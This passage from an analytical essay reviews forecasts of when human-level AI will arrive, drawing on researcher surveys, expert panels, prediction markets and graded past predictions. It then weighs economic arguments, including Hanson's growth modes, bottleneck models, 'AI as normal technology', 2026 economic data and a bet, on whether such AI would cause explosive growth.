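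The complaint fits Kurzweil less well, because he has kept the same year as it has gone from 30 years away to three. Moravec's point about hardware also helps his case. Simon and Minsky extrapolated from programs on computers far slower than any estimate of the brain's speed, whereas Kurzweil's forecast implied that computers that slow would not reach human-level AI.

In surveys of AI researchers, the forecast date has moved earlier. In 2016 they gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2061, which was 45 years away. In 2022 they said 2060, and in 2023 they said 2047, which was only 24 years away. The date moved 14 years earlier between 2016 and 2023, whereas it would have moved seven years later if researchers had always expected AI to be the same distance off.

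### Every task or every occupation

In the 2023 survey, the forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues the year before the survey. The survey asked in two different ways about machines outperforming people at everything.

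The first question, which 1,714 people answered, was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, which 774 people answered, was about "full automation of labor", the point when machines meet the same standard for every occupation. Both questions included instructions to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

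The researchers surveyed gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task by 2047 and be able to do every occupation by 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every occupation too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *AI Impacts Survey* that the gap between the dates makes no sense, and thinks the researchers were probably thinking more clearly when they gave the earlier one.

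Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.
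- People may think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task".
- Some may have answered about when employers would actually replace people, despite the instructions.

The middle two seem quite plausible. People can easily agree that a machine could do "every task" without picturing a surgeon dealing with unexpected bleeding. If that happened, the later date may reflect more careful thought about what human-level AI has to do, even if 2116 is far too late. In a later reanalysis that gave the two questions equal weight, the median expert's estimate of the chance of full automation was 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

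Even with the same definition, the forecast date depended heavily on how the question was worded. Half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their answers averaged 17 years away. The other half estimated the chance by particular years, and their answers implied 34 years. The 2047 figure combines the two groups, so using only the first wording could have moved it to about 2040, and using only the second to about 2057.

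### What forecasters expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). It asked them about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour.

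The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, they gave it a 50% chance by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

News reports often leave out the assumption that AGI will arrive this century. If the chance of that is 80%, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. It reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is approximate, because the medians it combines may come from different people, but it shows that the typical expert thinks AGI becomes more likely than not sometime after 2050.

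The panel's question is when more than half of the panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, so someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will take ten years to accept it should answer 2045. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had criticised an earlier question for similarly confusing what is true with what panelists will say, and the institute revised its report. Predicting agreement is a sensible way to settle a question that has no accepted test, but it makes the dates later if Kurzweil is right that consensus will come long after AGI arrives.

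Other forecasters use other milestones. Metaculus' best-known question about general AI requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing trends in the 2030s.

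The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concentrates on a much narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's expected dates have moved slightly earlier. An Automated Coder could speed up AI research enormously but might still be unable to do most other jobs.

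| Who | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines beat people at every task, and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same for every occupation | 2116 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI beats top professionals at nearly all desk work, and the panel agrees | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
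| Metaculus, October 2025 | AI passes a long Turing test with expert questioning | 2029 |

The dates in the table evidently depend on who was asked as well as on the definition. The panel's standard leaves out physical work and lets the AI cost more than a person, so it should be easier to meet than "every task". Yet the experts gave a slightly later date in 2026 than the researchers had given in 2023.

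Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports similar dates from an older survey. Respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person by around 2040–2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. This is a much lower standard than the panel's, so today's forecasters expect a more capable AI at about the time experts a decade earlier expected a less capable one.

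People who work at AI companies expect much faster progress than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 US adults (sample sizes from Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*). 91% of the staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff also think that by then AI could handle four-fifths or more of the work they do now, compared with 5% of US workers.

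Anthropic's employees see new models early, but they chose to work there and benefit if AI succeeds. Their jobs also differ from other people's. Someone who writes software has more reason to expect AI to take over most of their work than someone who repairs roofs, even if both have the same opinion of AI. Making a Nobel-level discovery is a different threshold from human-level AI, since almost no human has made one.

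### Most recent forecasts were too slow

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that expecting the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have worked well.

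Todd's forecasts are a good example because he was more optimistic than most. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. That August he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier.

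Todd gives two reasons for these misses. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he had assumed it would partly return to its older, slower rate. He had also projected scores in a straight line. If a score rises from 10% to 20% in a year, a straight line puts it at 30% a year later, but benchmarks were following the kind of curve on which it would double again, to 40%.

The largest errors were in mathematics. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer in the next survey, presented in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2024), was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI's agents solved one such problem, Navier–Stokes, in 2026. The expert panel came slightly closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues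 (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected rapid progress in maths, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Sceptics of the AI business have been wrong too. In November 2024 the writer Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu points out that Meta's revenue grew from $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025.

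Some well-known forecasts, however, were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the boldest public predictions about AI. Of the five that had come due by September, only one was right, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four wrong ones include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete.

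This conflicts with Todd's conclusion less than it seems to. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would call it only a little too optimistic. Todd also mostly scored numerical forecasts, such as those of test results and revenue, whereas the ledger collects the loudest claims, many of them about AI replacing people.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027, was also too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to 75%. At 65%, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expect it to take longer because they think growth in computing power and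 research staff will slow.

### Why a run of surprises doesn't give a date

A reader might correct the long-range forecasts by the size of the recent errors, reasoning that if experts' forecasts for mathematics were decades too late, their forecasts for human-level AI may be decades too late as well.

The forecasts in the 2023 survey cannot all be wrong by the same amount. Respondents expected AI to solve a problem like Navier–Stokes in about 2050, three years after they expected machines to beat people at every task. The solution came about 24 years early. If every forecast were off by that much, machines would have surpassed people at every task in 2023, when the best models could barely do research mathematics. Progress in mathematics sped up far more than progress elsewhere, largely because computers can check the answers. The same researchers expected a machine to be able to install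 the wiring in a new house by about 2040, and the progress in mathematics doesn't show that forecast to be wrong.

The misses are also less independent than they look. FrontierMath scores, LiveCodeBench Pro scores and METR's time horizons all rose faster than expected largely because the same few models improved, so ten such misses are closer to one surprise than to ten. And Todd's forecasts cover only 18 months, while some experts' dates differ from Kurzweil's by two decades or more.

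Finally, forecasters were scored mainly on what is easy to measure. The best models still do real work less well than Epoch AI's employees, and most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Human-level AI in Kurzweil's sense depends on the abilities that improve last, and a forecaster could underestimate progress on every benchmark and still predict those abilities correctly.

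Even so, the recent record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of a late date. The panel answered in April and May 2026, months before OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes, and its members had already been surprised once that spring. They expected the longest software task that AI could finish with 80% reliability to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year, but METR measured a model at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

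## Whether it amounts to a revolution

Machines could match people at everything and still change the world only about as much as the personal computer did. Whether human-level AI would be a revolution depends on how much change a revolution requires, and Kurzweil's standard for that differs from the one most economists would use.

### Two ways to count to three

Kurzweil counts strong AI as the third revolution, after genetics and nanotechnology. On this reading, it would be a revolution because its intelligence would drive the other two, and its effects would appear as cures, longer lives and new ways of making things.

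The other way of counting takes farming and industry as the first two revolutions, and treats a revolution as a lasting increase in how fast the economy grows. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, used the same comparison to define "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is about effects rather than abilities, so a system that couldn't tidy a kitchen might be transformative if it did most of the world's research. A human-level system might not qualify if it cost more than the people it could replace.

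The two readings can give different answers. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the economist Robin Hanson argues that even radical nanotechnology would not cause a jump in growth, because it would mainly lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which is a small part of the US economy. By Hanson's standard, one of Kurzweil's three revolutions is not a revolution. And a pill that prevented dementia would be a triumph on Kurzweil's reading, even if it lowered measured output by making years of paid care unnecessary.

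### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the history of the world economy as a few long periods of steady growth. Within each period, output doubles at a regular interval. Then a new way of life with a much shorter doubling time takes over. For early periods, Hanson uses population estimates, because output grows about as fast as population when nearly everyone lives close to subsistence.

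| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings, as of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 225,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | 60 times | 10 |

A third jump of similar size would divide the 15-year doubling time by 60 to 250, reducing it to between three months and 22 days. After a year, the economy would be 16 times as large at the slower rate and about 100,000 times as large at the faster one. Hanson's article gives shorter doubling times, from a week to a month. These seem to come from a version of his model in which the change from farming to industry is still incomplete and the industrial doubling time eventually falls to about six years.

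Hanson's method is much less informative about when the jump would come. If each mode lasted for a similar number of doublings, the jump would already be overdue. He also considers an earlier period in which the largest animal brains doubled in size 16 times. If industry lasted for a similar number of doublings, the next jump would come around 2075.

Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and even the number of modes is uncertain. One version of the model fits the data best with an extra mode between farming and industry, which Hanson finds hard to interpret. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thinks the historical data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may be no more useful than informal debate.

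Hanson tested the model by fitting it to data from before 1900. One version predicted that the economy would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, and it grew 37-fold. The version he prefers predicted only 22-fold. The first result is impressive, but industrial growth had already begun by 1900, and it is easier to project an acceleration that has started than one that hasn't. The series is a good reason not to rule out another jump, but whether AI could cause one depends on how it would affect growth.

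### How replacing labour could speed up growth

Hanson thinks only a change that affects nearly everything could cause another jump, and human time is the one thing that nearly everything needs. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages.

Machines have been replacing workers for centuries without causing an explosion, because they took over some tasks and made the remaining human ones more valuable. Mass-produced cars put saddle makers out of work but raised the pay of car designers. Like Moravec, Hanson pictures machines as a rising sea that floods human tasks one by one. He adds that there may be a wide plateau near human level, where a small further improvement would let machines take over a huge number of jobs at once.

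In an ordinary economic model, investment adds machines but not workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. If machines can do the workers' jobs, investment adds workers too. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes a loop in which more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital.

Suppose an economy has $2.50 of machines for every dollar of yearly output, invests 20% of its output in new machines, and loses 5% of its machines to wear each year. New machines add 8% to the stock, so it grows by 3% a year. If the machines do all the work, output also grows by 3%, even with no more people. Suppose engineers then double what each machine can produce. The same 20% of output buys twice as many machines relative to the stock, and growth rises to 11%. Another doubling raises it to 27%. Better machines permanently raise the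 growth rate in this economy, whereas in an ordinary one the shortage of workers eventually slows growth again.

Better machines come from research, which also takes labour. In the growth model that most discussions of AI rely on, a shortage of research inputs limits technological progress, as the economist Phil Trammell explains in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*. If AI could do the research, a growing economy could pay for more research, and the resulting ideas would make it grow faster still. AI companies already have a weak version of this loop, since AI does some of their research.

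### The bottleneck objection

Computing has been getting cheaper for a long time without the transformation Kurzweil expected cheap computing to bring. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Productivity has risen far less than computing power, and US growth has stayed at around 2% a year.

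Jones's explanation is that production depends on weak links. The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of parts that worked, but the failure of one rubber seal destroyed it. Similarly, a company that can design a drug in a minute still has to wait for clinical trials.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this idea into a formula. Let *s* be the share of the economy's costs that goes to some group of tasks, and suppose machines become infinitely productive at those tasks while everything else stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by:

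(1 / (1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily the economy can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. At zero, tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At one or above, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of the others, and infinite productivity at a few tasks makes total output infinite.

When σ is 0.5, the same model is easy to work out for finite improvements too. If machines become *a* times as productive at the automated tasks, output is multiplied by 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*a*):

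| Share of the economy automated | 10 times as productive | 100 times | Infinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the size of software) | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| One third (about half of all wages) | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| Two thirds | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |

If AI automates a third of the economy, automating another third doubles output, while raising its productivity at the first third from ten times human level to infinity adds almost nothing. The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters much more to output than how well it does any one of them, so a machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis without much effect on GDP.

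The results depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3, at which infinite productivity in a third of the economy would raise output by a little under a fifth. At 0.75, it would more than triple output. To estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in the past, they asked ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

They then simulate the future, with automation speeding up research as well as production. If machines keep improving relative to workers as they have in business generally, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been on the old trend. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. A real economy would run out of energy and materials first, but the model shows how much growth depends on whether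 the last few tasks can be automated.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take these bottlenecks. They also disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. The objection is very strong against an AI that does only desk work, but much weaker against strong AI in Kurzweil's full sense, because no task would still need a person if a machine had the whole range of human abilities. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If those are the last to be automated, they will also determine when growth takes off.

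### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and expect it to take decades to transform the economy, even if its abilities improve quickly. They call this view "AI as normal technology", though they don't mean that the effects will be small or easy to predict.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the path from a new ability to an economic effect into four stages. Developers create the ability, companies build products around it, users learn to work with those products, and finally organisations and laws change. Different factors limit how fast each stage can go, and a more capable model mostly helps with the first. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* give the example of factory electrification, where replacing a steam engine with an electric motor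 achieved little until owners redesigned the whole factory around electric power.

The two also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model in a day, but they may not use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Some barriers have nothing to do with users. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. And if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer arguments, their gains cancel out.

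The best reply is that human-level AI could do much of the adapting itself. Unlike an electric motor, a machine with the full range of human abilities could learn a company's procedures, reorganise the work and pass on what it had learned to other copies. Companies absorb new employees in months rather than decades. A contributor to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to jobs that required thinking, but that it isn't clear where they would go if machines did the thinking too. oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

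This is a good answer to the claim that learning and reorganising must take decades. It is less convincing about legal limits, since even an excellent surgeon who moves abroad can't operate without a licence. Change would probably come quickly to software and slowly to hospitals, and the slow sectors would hold back the economy as a whole, as in the bottleneck model.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Their account fits current AI. The best models still fall short of a competent employee at real work, so companies have to redesign jobs around them. The reply concerns a machine that could take over a job without that redesign.

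### The economy in late 2026

The latest US growth figures are good but not revolutionary. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) puts growth at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. Growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter, though. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives a rate of only 0.2% for the end of 2025.

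AI's direct contribution to U.S. GDP so far comes largely from spending on building it. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton observes that AI investment was adding a great deal to spending. But much of that money bought imported equipment, which counts as other countries' output. When he wrote, the first estimate of third-quarter growth was 3.4%, compared with an average of 3.1% since 1947.

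Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better measure of whether AI is helping people produce more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that it rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Over the full year it rose by only 2.4%, a rate at which it would take 29 years to double. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore only recovered to about its long-run average, and the recovery began before most companies used AI.

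The laboratories' revenues look much more like an explosion. According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, OpenAI's revenue grew by about 200–300% in 2025 and Anthropic's by about 800%, and Anthropic's then tripled in a single quarter of 2026. By Todd's count, their combined revenue reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July, which is still only about 0.3% of the US economy. If it tripled every year, it would exceed today's US economy in a little over five years, so either this growth slows a great deal or the economy changes radically.

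Employment data are harder to interpret. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs, or about 4.5% fewer, than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall arose mostly because employers hired fewer people, not because workers lost their jobs.

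The report says AI may be responsible, but that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could not do most office jobs, so something else probably started the decline, even if AI has since prolonged it.

The evidence about new graduates points more directly to AI. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that among graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, employment initially fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. High interest rates are a weaker explanation because they should affect other graduates too. But technology companies hired unusually many people during the pandemic, and later cutbacks could have affected some of the same graduates.

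Workers' share of output, at 52.7%, is also the lowest since the series began in 1947. We would expect this if machines were replacing labour, but the share had been declining for years before language models arrived.

### A bet on explosive growth

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill and three other people bet on whether AI will cause explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person has risen at least 15% above its previous peak within about a year. Otherwise Moll's side wins.

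| | Fast growth | No fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | MacAskill $10,000, Samuel Albanie $25,000, Tom Cohen $25,000 | Moll $40,000, Andrew Ho $200,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $240,000 |

The odds are four to one, so the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

Output per person in a quarter must be 15% above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier, so merely recovering from a recession does not count as explosive growth. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and then returned to 100, it would have grown by nearly 18%, but it would have to reach 115 for MacAskill to win. The terms also count only human beings as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

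If MacAskill won the bet, it would be strong evidence of a revolution in the economic sense, provided that AI caused the growth, which the terms do not require. The United States last grew as fast as 15% a year while mobilising for the Second World War. But an economy growing at that rate doubles in about five years, far slower than it would after a third jump that followed Hanson's pattern.

A win for Moll would settle much less. MacAskill would lose even if growth of 10% a year for five years made the country 61% richer per person. He would also lose in Jones and Tonetti's explosive scenario, where growth doesn't reach 10% until about 2040. The bet doesn't test Kurzweil's reading, because a cure for ageing could arrive before 2034 without raising output by 15% in a year.
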